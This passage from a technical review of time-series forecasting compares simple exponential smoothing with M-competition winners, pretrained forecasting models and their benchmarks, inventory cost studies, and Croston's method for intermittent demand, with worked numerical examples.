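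The design somewhat favoured the perceptron, because Makridakis and colleagues tried ten ways of preparing the data, such as seasonal adjustment and removing a trend, and kept the one that gave the perceptron its lowest MASE on the test months. A different choice would have lowered its one-month sMAPE to 8.0%, still higher than SES's. A more serious limitation for the learning methods was that each network learned from a single short series.

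### Smoothing inside the M4 winner

The M4 competition ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018, with €27,000 in prizes, according to the University of Nicosia. It had 100,000 series, over thirty times as many as M3, and also scored prediction intervals. The overall scores for point forecasts included:

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 13.56 | 1.912 | 1.000 |
| SES | 13.09 | 1.885 | 0.975 |
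| Comb | 12.56 | 1.663 | 0.898 |
| Theta | 12.31 | 1.696 | 0.897 |
| Winner (Smyl) | 11.37 | 1.536 | 0.821 |

SES scored 0.975, only 2.5% better than Naive2. Holt's method scored 0.971 and the damped trend 0.907. Comb, the average of the three, was more accurate than any one of them. SES forecasts too little growth on a trending series and Holt's method often forecasts too much, so some of their errors cancel. According to *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' account of the results, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations of mostly statistical methods. All six pure machine-learning entries did worse than Comb, and only one beat Naive2.

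The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined smoothing equations that track the level and season of each series with an LSTM that forecasts the rest (Smyl, 2020, *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*). For monthly data, Smyl used Winters's equations for the level and the seasonal factors, with their weights A and B, but left out the trend. The network's input is the recent observations divided by the level and their seasonal factors. Its output is a multiplier g_h for each horizon, and the forecast is ℓ_T × g_h × the seasonal factor for the month being forecast.

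On the spare-part orders with A = 0.4, the level after week eight is 117.3, and the last four orders divided by that level are 1.023, 1.006, 1.040 and 1.014. If every multiplier were 1, the forecast would be 117.3 at all horizons, the same as SES. If the network had learned that series with this pattern usually stay 2% above their smoothed level, the forecast would be 119.7.

Each series has its own A, B and starting seasonal factors, but many series share the network's weights. Training adjusts all these parameters together to reduce the forecast error. Forecasters call learning across series "cross-learning". It removes the main weakness of the 2018 study's networks, because thousands of series contribute to each weight. The runner-up also learned across series, but its algorithm only chose the weights for averaging several statistical forecasts.

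### Two hundred deep networks

Commentators on M4 objected that the competition and the 2018 study had not made full use of deep learning (networks with many layers). Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) replied in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* that no mature deep learning software had existed in early 2017, when they did the earlier work. They repeated the test with four kinds of deep network from an Amazon toolkit, training 50 networks of each kind on all the series together and taking the median of the 200 forecasts.

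On the same 1,045 series, the deep networks' median forecast had an sMAPE of 10.4% and a MASE of 0.86, compared with 11.0% and 0.88 for the median of ETS and ARIMA. The networks were 8% worse than that median one month ahead but 8% better eighteen months ahead.

Makridakis and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the errors each method minimises. ETS and ARIMA are fitted to minimise one-step errors, while the deep networks are trained on all 18 horizons at once. To test this, they fitted Holt's method twice, first minimising its one-step errors and then its average error over 18 steps. The second version was less accurate at short horizons and more accurate at long ones. A forecaster who mainly needs long-range forecasts can fit a smoothing benchmark the same way with little extra work.

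No single kind of network had a lower sMAPE than ETS over the whole horizon, and the best kind scored 11.25%. The 2022 study did not include SES, which had scored 11.26% on these series in 2018 but had a higher MASE than that network, 0.97 against 0.93. On all 3,003 M3 series, the 200 networks had an sMAPE of 12.3%, against 13.0% for the statistical pair and 13.1% for the Theta method. The M3 test data had been public for two decades by then, so this was an easier test than a live competition.

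Training the 200 networks and forecasting the 1,045 series took 20,680 minutes, or about two weeks, while the two statistical methods took 78 minutes. Choosing the networks' settings took another 7,289 hours of computing, about ten months.

### How a pretrained model makes a forecast

Users apply a pretrained forecasting model without fitting it, so this burden falls on the developer. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes one family of such models. The smaller model, t0-alpha, has 102 million weights.

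The software first subtracts the history's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that series of very different sizes reach the network on a similar scale. The latest of the eight orders, 119, becomes about 0.9. A further transformation compresses extreme values. The software then cuts the series into patches of 32 consecutive observations and converts each patch into a list of 512 numbers. Eight weekly orders would fill only a quarter of one patch, and the software would mark the rest as missing.

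The lists pass through a stack of attention layers. Each layer updates every patch's list with a weighted average of the lists for that patch and earlier ones. SES also takes a weighted average of the past, but its weights depend only on age, while attention weights depend on the data. A patch from a year ago can therefore count for more than last month's if its pattern matches the current one.

The last layer converts the result into quantiles for the next 32 periods, and the software reverses the rescaling. The outcome should fall below the 90% quantile nine times out of ten. During training, developers score each quantile with the pinball loss. For the quantile q, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds q to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 1 − q. If the 90% quantile is 10 too low, the loss is 9, and if it is 10 too high, the loss is 1. With the 90%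 quantile, the average loss is smallest when 90% of outcomes fall below the forecast. For the 50% quantile, the loss is half the absolute error, so the point forecast is a median.

Developers train these models on a mixture of real and artificial series. Meyer and colleagues trained t0-alpha on about 3 million real series and 21 million artificial ones, which took 28 hours on four graphics processors. Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, has about 330 million weights. Google trained it on more than a trillion data points, including Wikipedia page views and Google search statistics.

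### Leaderboards and their baselines

Developers compare pretrained models on public benchmarks. GIFT-Eval has 97 forecasting tasks from 23 datasets, with intervals from seconds to years. For each task, it divides the model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast, and the final score is the geometric mean of these ratios. The benchmark fev-bench has 100 tasks and reports a skill score, which is 1 minus a similar mean of ratios, as a percentage. TIME scores models as GIFT-Eval does, on 98 tasks from 50 newer datasets. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues reported these standings among models that forecast without further training:

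| Model | GIFT-Eval, MASE ratio | fev-bench, skill | TIME, MASE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.667 | 48.7 | 0.640 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.698 | 47.3 | 0.662 |
| t0-beta | 0.687 | 46.7 | 0.665 |
| Toto-2.0 (2.5 billion weights) | 0.696 | 44.4 | 0.642 |
| Seasonal naive | 1 | 0 | 1 |

TimesFM-3 ranked first on all three. The table omits some models that did better than some of those it includes, and the full leaderboards also include combinations and models with task-specific training.

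The leading models clearly beat the seasonal naive forecast, but that is a weak baseline for series with little seasonality or a strong trend. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench also include automatic ETS and ARIMA as baselines. Meyer and colleagues left both methods out of their tables because, they wrote, pretrained models systematically outperform them. Automatic ETS may choose SES for some series, but its score is an average over many models, so it doesn't show how SES alone would perform.

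Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026), in *FETS Benchmark*, raise another objection to the baselines. Firms that forecast energy use often rely on decision-tree methods such as XGBoost, tuned for one task and given extra information such as the weather. GIFT-Eval has no tree methods, and fev-bench runs its tree methods without the extra information. Obermeier and colleagues therefore ran tuned trees on 54 energy datasets. The pretrained Chronos-2 still did best, with a median error of 0.472 against 0.611 for XGBoost. The paper also cites a study of electricity prices in five European markets in which methods trained for the task beat every pretrained model, although the pretrained models had no weather or demand data.

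SES cannot use extra information, such as planned promotions. Meyer and colleagues ran t0-alpha on 30 fev-bench tasks with and without data of this kind that was known in advance. The extra data raised its skill score from 36.7 to 43.0. It halved the loss on German electricity prices but made the forecasts worse on 11 tasks. *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, a 2025 review, notes that the M competitions mostly tested single series without such information, so they could not measure this advantage.

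### Test series that were in the training data

A large network can memorise part of its training data, so if that data included the test series, its score partly reflects memorisation. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an estimate that even a 0.1% overlap between training and test data can shift the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points. They also note that the developers of the first Chronos models trained them on the monthly M4 series and held back only the last 18 months of each.

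Benchmark organisers handle overlap between training and test data in several ways. Developers who enter fev-bench declare their training datasets. If a task uses one of those datasets, the model receives the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. This rule applied to eight tasks for t0-alpha and lowered its skill score from 42.9 to 42.2. The rule depends on developers knowing and reporting what they trained on. TS-Arena, a live platform, collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, but Obermeier and colleagues point out that it does not yet include tuned trees for comparison.

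### 7,200 simulated series

To avoid this problem, Ebrahim and colleagues generated series from nine kinds of random process, with histories of 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations and 200 series for each of the 36 combinations. ARIMA or ETS models describe most of the processes exactly. The others include processes with a level that jumps, growth that levels off, or intermittent demand. The researchers fixed the main protocol, with five hypotheses, before making any forecast.

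They compared TimesFM-3 with the seasonal naive forecast, Theta, automatic ETS, automatic ARIMA, and the mean of the last three. SES by itself was not in the test. To compare consistency across very different series, they divided each method's average MASE in a combination by the lowest MASE that any method achieved there. A ratio of 1 means that the method was the best. The table gives the median and the largest ratio over the 36 combinations:

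| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Where the worst occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | Growth that levels off, 48 observations |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | Drifting season, 200 observations |
| Automatic ETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | Drifting season, 24 observations |
| Mean of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | Drifting season, 24 observations |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | Drifting season, 24 observations |
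| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | Drifting season, 200 observations |

TimesFM-3 was the best method in only 16 of the 36 combinations, but it was never far behind the best one. The damped trend also owed much of its success in M1 to avoiding very large errors. Four other pretrained models lacked this robustness, with worst ratios from 2.18 to 3.06, about as bad as automatic ARIMA's or worse.

The worst ratios also depend on which other methods are in the test. In the standard design, the classical methods were given the 12-month cycle of the seasonal data. With 24 months of history, ETS and ARIMA almost never used it, so they did badly compared with the seasonal naive forecast. Ebrahim and colleagues repeated the experiment with random parameters and had the classical methods test for seasonality first, as in M4. The test needs three full cycles, so with 24 months it treated every series as non-seasonal.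 On the drifting seasonal series, the MASE of automatic ARIMA stayed at 2.30, but that of the seasonal naive forecast rose from 1.09 to 4.26, so it was no longer the baseline for the ratio. The worst ratio was then 1.58 for ARIMA and 1.55 for TimesFM-3. The researchers chose the worst ratio as a summary only after fixing the protocol.

Automatic ARIMA had 21% to 24% less error than TimesFM-3 on the drifting seasonal data with four or more cycles. The researchers had expected the classical methods to be more accurate wherever they contained the true model, and by the widest margin on the shortest series, but the pretrained model was more accurate on those.

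The simulated series most like the spare-part orders had a level that moved in small random steps and jumped once, 70% of the way through the history, by ten noise standard deviations. TimesFM-3 was only slightly more accurate than the classical methods here, but its 80% intervals were much better calibrated. They contained the outcome 83% to 89% of the time and were about half as wide as the classical methods' intervals, which contained it 97% to almost 100% of the time. The classical intervals were too wide because the jump inflated the estimates of the error variance, as it did for the eight orders.

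Beyond two years, the pretrained models could fail badly. Ebrahim and colleagues extended the horizon to 48 months and included series that had grown and then levelled off near 200. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last month, and those of two other pretrained models fell to 98 and 146. TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 8.37, compared with 1.11 for the naive forecast, which is SES with α = 1. Nobody knows why the models forecast a decline.

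### The M4 series again, and new economic data

Simulated data are tidier than real data, so Ebrahim and colleagues also ran the methods on 1,000 monthly M4 series. They scored the official 18-month test period as the competition had:

| Method | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up in M4 | 0.889 | 0.831 |
| Winner of M4 (Smyl) | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.929 | 0.862 |
| Mean of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.929 | 0.868 |
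| Automatic ARIMA | 0.939 | 0.891 |
| Automatic ETS | 0.966 | 0.900 |
| Comb | 0.982 | 0.911 |
| Theta | 1.006 | 0.926 |
| Naive2 | 1.092 | 1.000 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.161 |

TimesFM-3 was about as accurate as the entries that came fifth to seventh in 2018, and four entries did better than every pretrained model. The score of 0.911 is for Comb, not SES, which had done much worse in the full competition.

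The size of TimesFM-3's improvement in the table depends on the baseline. Its MASE is 29% lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast, 15% lower than Naive2's, 5% lower than Comb's, and equal to that of the mean of three classical methods. A leaderboard that reports only the comparison with the seasonal naive forecast overstates the improvement for a firm that already uses a good classical method.

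These 1,000 series all had at least 120 months of history, so the sample excludes short series. The pretrained models may also have trained on some M4 data. For a cleaner test, Ebrahim and colleagues took 101 monthly series on the US economy, such as interest rates, and forecast January 2025 to June 2026 from the previous 20 years of data. TimesFM-3's documented real-world training data end in November 2023, so it cannot have memorised the outcomes.

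Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, and the mean of the classical methods had 0.556. TimesFM-3 had 0.607, but statistical tests found no significant difference between it and any classical method except the seasonal naive forecast, which it beat. A few series raised its average error. For example, it extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates far beyond what happened. These results cover only 101 related economic series over a single period, so they are not enough to determine which method is better, but they show no sign of a large advantage for the pretrained model.

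### Short histories and the cost of estimation

The pretrained models' advantage was clearest on short histories. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave every method only the last 24 months of the same M4 series, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.05, compared with 1.10 for the mean of the classical methods, 1.13 for automatic ETS and 1.18 for automatic ARIMA. With 48 months, the mean of the classical methods had caught up.

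A second check, on the simulated ARIMA series, shows why. The researchers ran a version of ARIMA that was given the true form of the model and had to estimate only its parameters. This version beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 combinations. With 24 observations, automatic ARIMA had 10% to 14% more error than this version on three of the processes, because it also had to select the model. Hyndman's 2001 simulation found the same weakness in automatic selection, which SES avoids.

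Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, argue that the main limitation of classical models is often how people estimate them, not the models themselves. They simulate very many series from a classical family such as exponential smoothing, each with different parameters, and train a neural network to forecast them. The network, which never trains on a real series, then serves as an estimator for that family. On the M1 data, their network for additive exponential smoothing had the lowest median error of the 21 entries compared, which included several other ways of estimating the same models. If the result holds more widely, part of the gap between smoothing and large networks comes from estimation on short series and can be closed while keeping the smoothing model. But the result is for the whole additive family, not SES alone, and M1 is an old collection whose test data have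 been public since 1982.

### When the trend is weak

Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, tested in July whether pretrained models owe their success to better forecasts of trends. The test used 36 series from 19 public datasets and eight forecast origins per series. Six methods made 288 forecasts each, 1,728 in all. Cherif measured the strength of the trend by splitting each series into a smooth component, a seasonal one and a remainder:

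F = max(0, 1 − variance of remainder / variance of smooth component plus remainder)

F is near 0 when the remainder accounts for most of the movement and near 1 when the smooth component does. Cherif split the series at the median, 0.816. The average MASE was:

| Method | Weaker trend | Stronger trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Theta | 1.18 | 1.49 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.13 | 1.74 |
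| Holt-Winters | 1.67 | 1.64 |

The pretrained model, Chronos-Bolt, won on 78% of the series with weaker trends and 44% of those with stronger trends. Its advantage over Holt-Winters was statistically significant only for the series with weaker trends.

Cherif then simulated series with a known trend and compared the slope of each forecast with the true slope. On a straight line, Chronos-Bolt forecast 80% of the true slope and Holt-Winters forecast 102%. On exponential growth the figures were 36% and 98%. Chronos-Bolt therefore did well because it flattened trends, which helps when the apparent trend is mostly noise. The damped trend and the halved slope in Theta work for the same reason.

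SES goes furthest in this direction because it forecasts no slope, but Cherif did not include it. The Holt-Winters version tested always had a trend, even for series that had none, and it did much worse than the seasonal naive forecast on the weaker-trend group. A comparison with SES on seasonally adjusted data, or with automatic ETS, which can drop the trend, would be much more informative for that group. Two datasets, readings from a gas furnace and a series of half-hourly electricity demand, also account for most of the gap between Holt-Winters and Chronos-Bolt. The average MASE over all 19 datasets was 1.98 for Holt-Winters and 1.36 for Chronos-Bolt. Without those two datasets, it was 1.47 and 1.34.

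Another weakness is that a high trend strength, F, does not mean a slope will continue. Daily exchange rates scored 0.99, among the highest, although they behave much like random walks. The smooth component follows any slow movement, including a level that wanders without direction. A forecaster therefore cannot use F alone to choose between SES and Holt's method.

Many of the series are also well known, such as the monthly airline passenger totals that textbooks have used for decades. Chronos's training data may include some of them, but it cannot include the study's simulated series.

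### Computing cost and licences

Large models no longer take much longer to run than classical ones. Ebrahim and colleagues timed the methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 observations. On one processor core, Theta took 9 milliseconds per series, automatic ETS took 107 and automatic ARIMA took 2,370. TimesFM-3 took 25 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card and 47 on an ordinary processor. It also occupies about 1.3 gigabytes of memory, regardless of the number of series.

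For a retailer with 100 million series, one round of forecasts at these speeds would take about 11 days on one core with Theta, 29 days on one graphics card with TimesFM-3, and seven and a half years on one core with automatic ARIMA. Splitting the work across many machines would shorten these times. With a fixed α, one core can update SES for all 100 million series in well under a minute.

Licences can matter more than speed when a firm chooses a model. TimesFM-3 was the most robust model in the study, but Google allows only non-commercial use of its weights without a separate agreement, so a firm would need one to use the model in its stock system. Its predecessor, TimesFM-2.5, and the study's two Chronos models are licensed for commercial use, but their worst ratios on the simulated series were 2.18 or higher.

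## Stock control and retail sales, 1972 to 2026

Firms that keep stock pay for forecast errors in unsold goods, lost sales and late deliveries. A lower MASE is useful to them only if it reduces those costs. In 1964 the RAND analysts evaluated forecasts in dollars but could not estimate the cost of running out of stock, and few later studies have done so. Gardner attributes this to the expense, since researchers usually have to model the whole operation first.

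### Total cost and waiting time

Adshead and Price built such a model in 1987 for a British maker of industrial fasteners with annual sales of £4 million. They used the firm's data to simulate six manufacturing operations on 33 machines, and added up the forecast-dependent costs of holding stock, running out of it, and paying overtime. They tried SES, Brown's double smoothing and his quadratic version, each with a range of smoothing constants. The cost of running out was hard to measure, so they repeated the calculation under several assumptions. SES was clearly the cheapest under all of them, and the company adopted it. However, the test compared SES only with methods that extend a trend or a curve in full.

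Gardner (1990), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance in an Inventory Control System*, included the damped trend in a study of a US Navy distribution system with more than 50,000 items. Gardner simulated the system using nine years of actual daily demand and delivery times, and measured service by the average delay in filling a backorder, an order that arrives when the item is out of stock. Any method can shorten the delay if the Navy buys more stock, so Gardner compared the methods at equal levels of investment.

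The damped trend did better than the naive forecast, SES and Holt's method at every stock level. With $420 million of stock, the delay was six days (19%) shorter than with SES, then the Navy's standard method, which implies a delay of about 26 days instead of 32. Managers decided to keep the delay as it was and cut the stock by $30 million, or 7%. The study had cost $150,000, mostly for programming. However, the Navy's supply command was still using SES for some parts in 2018.

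The forecasting method that leads to the lowest costs also depends on an item's profit margin. In 1993 Flores and colleagues tested several methods on 967 demand series from a distributor of electronic components, counting the cost of stock above its target level and the margin lost on missed sales. SES with a fixed α cost least for items with margins above 10%, but the median of past demand cost less than SES for the rest. The median's result surprised the researchers, who warned that a broader study might change it.

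A simple model makes the result plausible. Suppose each unit short costs the firm m in lost margin and each unit left over costs c. The total cost is then a form of the pinball loss, and the cheapest forecast is the quantile m/(m + c) of demand, which is the median when m equals c and the 75% quantile when m is three times c. Demand for components often includes a few very large orders, which pull the mean above the median. SES estimates the mean, so stocking to its forecast leads the firm to buy too much of a low-margin item.

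A stock system usually records sales instead of demand, and the two differ when an item runs out. If customers want 130 units and the shelf holds 100, the system records 100. SES then forecasts too little, the buyer orders too little, and the item is more likely to run out again. In 1978 Bell proposed replacing the recorded figure for periods with stock-outs with the expected demand, given that demand was at least as large as the stock. If demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the stock is 100, the replacement is 116. Gardner reports in his review that this worked well in simulations as long as no more than half of the periods had stock-outs.

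### Too high after a sale, too low before one

Many products sell nothing in most periods. Forecasters call this intermittent demand, and it is common among spare parts. *Count data and intermittent demand*, a chapter of the online textbook on demand forecasting, notes that it is becoming more frequent. Firms now sell more variants of each product and store their sales by the day or hour, and an item that sells every week may sell nothing on most days. Slow sellers bring in little revenue but can account for much of the value of a firm's stock.

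SES handles such series badly. Suppose that one customer buys 12 units every fourth week, an average of 3 a week. After a long history, the level just after each sale settles at the same value, L. In the four weeks to the next sale, the level shrinks by the factor β = 1 − α four times and gains 12α from the sale, so

L = β⁴L + 12α, which gives L = 12α/(1 − β⁴)

With α = 0.2, L is 4.07, so the forecast just after a sale is 36% too high. It then falls each week, reaching 2.08, or 31% too low, for the week in which the customer returns. The four forecasts average exactly 3, so a manager who checks the average error over all weeks will find nothing wrong.

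This is expensive because a buyer typically reorders when a sale has just depleted the stock, and so uses the highest of the four forecasts. For a sale every p periods, the forecast at that moment is αp/(1 − β^p) times the true average. With α = 0.1 and a sale every ten weeks, it is 54% too high.

Croston (1972) found that when customers order constant quantities at fixed intervals, SES can lead to stocks of up to double the quantity needed. *Intermittent*, a page in the software company Infor's manual, says that smoothing usually leaves stocks too low. Either error can happen, depending on whether the buyer orders stock just after a sale or just before one.

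SES lowers its forecast between sales, even when the forecast should rise or stay level. If a few workshops restock a part when they run out, a sale becomes more likely the longer it has been since the last one, so the forecast should rise. If many people buy independently, the chance of a sale is the same every week, so the forecast should stay level.

### Croston's method on twelve weeks of sales

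Croston's remedy was to smooth the size of a sale and the interval between sales separately, and to update both only when a sale occurs. Write z for the smoothed size, p for the smoothed interval, and g_t for the number of weeks since the previous sale. In a week with a sale,

z_t = z_(t−1) + α(y_t − z_(t−1))

p_t = p_(t−1) + α(g_t − p_(t−1))

and in a week without one, both stay the same. The forecast for every future week is z_t/p_t, the expected size divided by the expected wait.

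Take a slow-moving part that sold 10 units in week three, 4 in week eight and 1 in week twelve. Its previous sale was in the week before the series starts. Both methods use α = 0.2 and begin with a forecast of 1.25 a week, which for Croston's method is a size of 5 divided by an interval of 4:

| Week | Sales | SES forecast after the week | Smoothed size | Smoothed interval | Croston forecast after the week |
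|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.64 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.11 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.69 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.35 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.58 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.08 | 6 | 3.8 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.67 | 5.6 | 4.04 | 1.39 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.33 | 5.6 | 4.04 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.07 | 5.6 | 4.04 | 1.39 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.85 | 5.6 | 4.04 | 1.39 |
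| 12 | 1 | 0.88 | 4.68 | 4.03 | 1.16 |

Sales average 1.25 units a week over the twelve weeks. The SES forecast ranges from 0.80 to 2.64, and Croston's from 1.16 to 1.58. If the buyer reorders after week three and delivery takes four weeks, the SES forecast for those four weeks is 10.6 units and Croston's is 6.3, compared with 5 at the average rate.

The interval must run from one sale to the next, so that sales in consecutive weeks are one week apart. For an item that sells every week, p is then 1 and the method gives the same forecasts as SES. The textbook chapter instead counts only the empty weeks between sales, so the interval for such an item is zero and the forecast requires dividing by zero.

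Croston's forecast is an average rate and does not predict when the next sale will come. The forecast is the same, 0.1 a week, for a part that sells one unit every 10 weeks and one that sells ten units every 100 weeks, but the second needs far more stock on the day a customer appears. According to the chapter, forecasters have no accepted method for the second kind, known as lumpy demand, and many stock up to the highest demand on record.

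### The Syntetos–Boylan correction

In 2001 Syntetos and Boylan showed that Croston's forecasts are too high on average. The method divides by the interval, and dividing by a number that varies gives a larger result, on average, than dividing by its mean. If the interval is equally likely to be 2 or 6 weeks, its average is 4, and 1/4 is 0.25, but the average of 1/2 and 1/6 is 0.33.

The size of the bias follows from the variance of the smoothed interval. Suppose that the chance of a sale is the same every week, with one sale every p weeks on average. The intervals then have variance p(p − 1), and smoothing multiplies this by α/(2 − α), as it does for the noise in a level. For a quantity that varies around p with variance V, the average of its reciprocal is approximately (1/p)(1 + V/p²). Croston's forecast is therefore too high by the factor

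1 + [α/(2 − α)] × (1 − 1/p)

With α = 0.2 and p = 4, it is about 8% too high. If sales are rare, 1 − 1/p is close to 1 and the factor is approximately 2/(2 − α). Dividing by that is the same as multiplying by 1 − α/2, which gives the corrected forecast that Syntetos and Boylan published in 2005:

(1 − α/2) × z_t/p_t

For the part in the table, the correction lowers the forecast after week twelve from 1.16 to 1.04. It is a little too strong for items that sell often. At p = 4 it leaves the forecast about 2.5% too low, and for an item that sells every week it makes an unbiased forecast 10% too low.

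Croston's method updates the forecast only when a sale occurs, so if customers stop buying the part, the forecast stays at 1.16 forever. Teunter, Syntetos and Babai therefore replaced the interval with the probability of a sale, which they smooth every week, counting 1 for a week with a sale and 0 for a week without. The forecast is this probability times the smoothed sale size, so it falls between sales and approaches zero if sales stop. If every sale is the same size, the method reduces to SES, so a forecaster needs a small smoothing constant for the probability to avoid the original problem.

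Shenstone and Hyndman found in 2005 that no statistical model underlies Croston's method or its corrected versions, because the candidate models don't have the properties of intermittent data. Formulas for the method's forecast variance are therefore approximations. SES also lacked an underlying model before Muth.

### Tests on real spare parts

Johnston and Boylan concluded from simulations in 1996 that Croston's method does better than SES when the average interval between sales is more than 1.25 periods. Results on real data were less consistent. In 2005, two papers co-written by Syntetos and Boylan compared the same methods on the same 3,000 series. Croston's method was consistently better than SES in the paper that used mean squared error, but not in the one that used other measures. Gardner's review notes that neither paper mentions the other.

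Eaves and Kingsman (2004) estimated the effect on stock using 11,203 repair parts from the inventories of Britain's Royal Air Force. Demand for the parts ranged from smooth to highly intermittent and was totalled by week, month or quarter. Results varied with the kind of demand and the length of the period, but the corrected Croston method was generally more accurate than the original, and both were significantly more accurate than SES. For the whole inventory, they calculated that SES would require 13.6% more investment in stock than the corrected method, or £285 million, which implies a stock of about £2.1 billion under the corrected method. The £285 million is an extrapolation from a simulation, but the sample was large and Gardner found the savings convincing.

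A poorly specified benchmark can mislead here as well. In 2004 Willemain and colleagues claimed that their patented method, which builds up total demand by resampling past demand, was significantly more accurate than both SES and Croston's method. Gardner and Koehler objected that the comparison calculated the variance of total demand for both benchmarks with the √m rule, which understates it when the level moves. The comparison also left out every corrected version of Croston's method.

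### Walmart's sales in the M5 competition

The M5 competition, held from March to June 2020, was the first M competition with intermittent series. Its data were the daily unit sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin over more than five years (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Each product in each store had its own series, 30,490 in all. With sums by product, department, store, state and other groupings, there were 42,840 series at twelve levels, up to the company's total. Teams forecast the next 28 days, and also had data on prices, holidays and the days on which stores accepted food benefits.

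The organisers dropped the absolute and percentage errors of M4. On a series that is mostly zeros, absolute error favours forecasts near zero, while they wanted forecasts of average sales. For each series they calculated the root mean squared scaled error:

RMSSE = √( mean squared error over the 28 days / mean squared one-step error of the naive method on the training data )

They then averaged the results, weighting each level equally and each series within a level in proportion to its recent dollar sales.

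Of the 24 benchmarks, one was SES. The organisers chose α between 0.1 and 0.3 for each product in each store, and summed the forecasts to get the higher levels. They did not adjust for the weekly cycle, so this was a weaker version of SES than the seasonally adjusted one in M1, M3 and M4. The best benchmark was automatic exponential smoothing (automatic ETS), which they ran and summed in the same way. Some of the scores were:

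| Method | All levels | Company total | One product in one store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.752 | 1.967 | 1.253 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.847 | 0.560 | 1.176 |
| SES | 0.969 | 0.921 | 0.932 |
| Croston | 0.957 | 0.900 | 0.926 |
| Corrected Croston | 0.957 | 0.902 | 0.919 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.671 | 0.426 | 0.915 |
| Winning team | 0.520 | 0.199 | 0.884 |

SES did worse overall than the seasonal naive forecast but much better for single products in single stores, where Croston's method and its correction improved on SES by only about 1%. Another benchmark, a set of small neural networks each trained on one series, scored 0.977 overall, slightly worse than SES.

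Automatic smoothing was 2% better than SES for single products and 54% better for the company total. A simple calculation shows how the gains can differ so much. If each of the 30,490 SES forecasts is wrong by a tenth of that series' random noise because SES ignores busy Saturdays, the squared error of one series rises by only 1%. In the total, however, these shared errors add up to 3,049 units of noise, while the independent noise mostly cancels and comes to about 175. A seasonal pattern that adds little to the error for one product therefore dominates the error for the whole company.

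Of the 5,507 teams, 415 (7.5%) beat automatic smoothing, the best benchmark. More than half did worse than the naive forecast. Teams also had difficulty choosing among their own forecasts. Of the 672 that had submitted at least one forecast that would have beaten the best benchmark, 257 chose one that did not as their final entry.

The winner, an undergraduate in South Korea named YeonJun Im, had 22.4% less error than automatic smoothing. Im used LightGBM, software that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Im trained 220 such models, each on the products of one store, or of one category or department within a store, and averaged six of them for each series. The inputs included past sales, prices, promotions and the calendar. Only the top five teams improved on the benchmark by more than 20%. In M3 and M4, the winners beat the corresponding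 benchmarks by less than 10%.

Part of the margin came from information that SES cannot use. Adding promotions and special events to one of the smoothing benchmarks reduced its error by 5.7%. Makridakis and colleagues considered seasonality more important, and attributed the rest of the winner's advantage to learning across products and the flexibility of the trees.

For one product in one store, the winner's error was 3% lower than that of automatic smoothing and 5% lower than that of SES. Shops restock their shelves at this level, so a retailer that wants forecasts only for restocking would gain much less than the headline figure.

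Weighting the series by sales value also affected the ranking. When the organisers ranked the methods on each series and counted every series equally, the winner came 13th among the top 50 teams and the runner-up 47th. Automatic smoothing had a better average rank than nine of the 50, including the runner-up. Weighting by dollars brings the score closer to what a retailer cares about, but the score still measures forecast error, and the organisers did not calculate the cost of Walmart's stock or its lost sales.

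### When a forecast of zero wins

Ebrahim and colleagues included intermittent demand in their simulation study of 2026. In each period, the chance of a sale was 0.3, and the average sale was 5 units. They scored forecasts for the next 12 periods with both MASE, which uses absolute errors, and RMSSE. The table gives the range of average scores over the study's four lengths of history:

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
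|---|---|---|
| Zero in every period | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| TimesFM-3, its usual forecast (the median) | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its nine quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| Mean of the history | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |
| Corrected Croston | 0.921–1.025 | 0.694–0.763 |

A forecast of zero has the best expected MASE because 70% of the periods have no sales, so the median is zero, and the median minimises the average absolute error. Sales average 5 in the other 30% of periods, so a forecast of zero has an expected absolute error of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. A forecast of 1.5, the true mean, misses by 1.5 in the periods without a sale and by about 3.5 in the others, which averages 2.1.

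A buyer who followed the MASE ranking would order no stock. Squared error reverses that ranking. The sizes in the simulation have a variance of 4, so the expected squared error of a zero forecast is 0.3 × (4 + 25), or 8.7. A forecast of 1.5 lowers this by 1.5², to 6.45.

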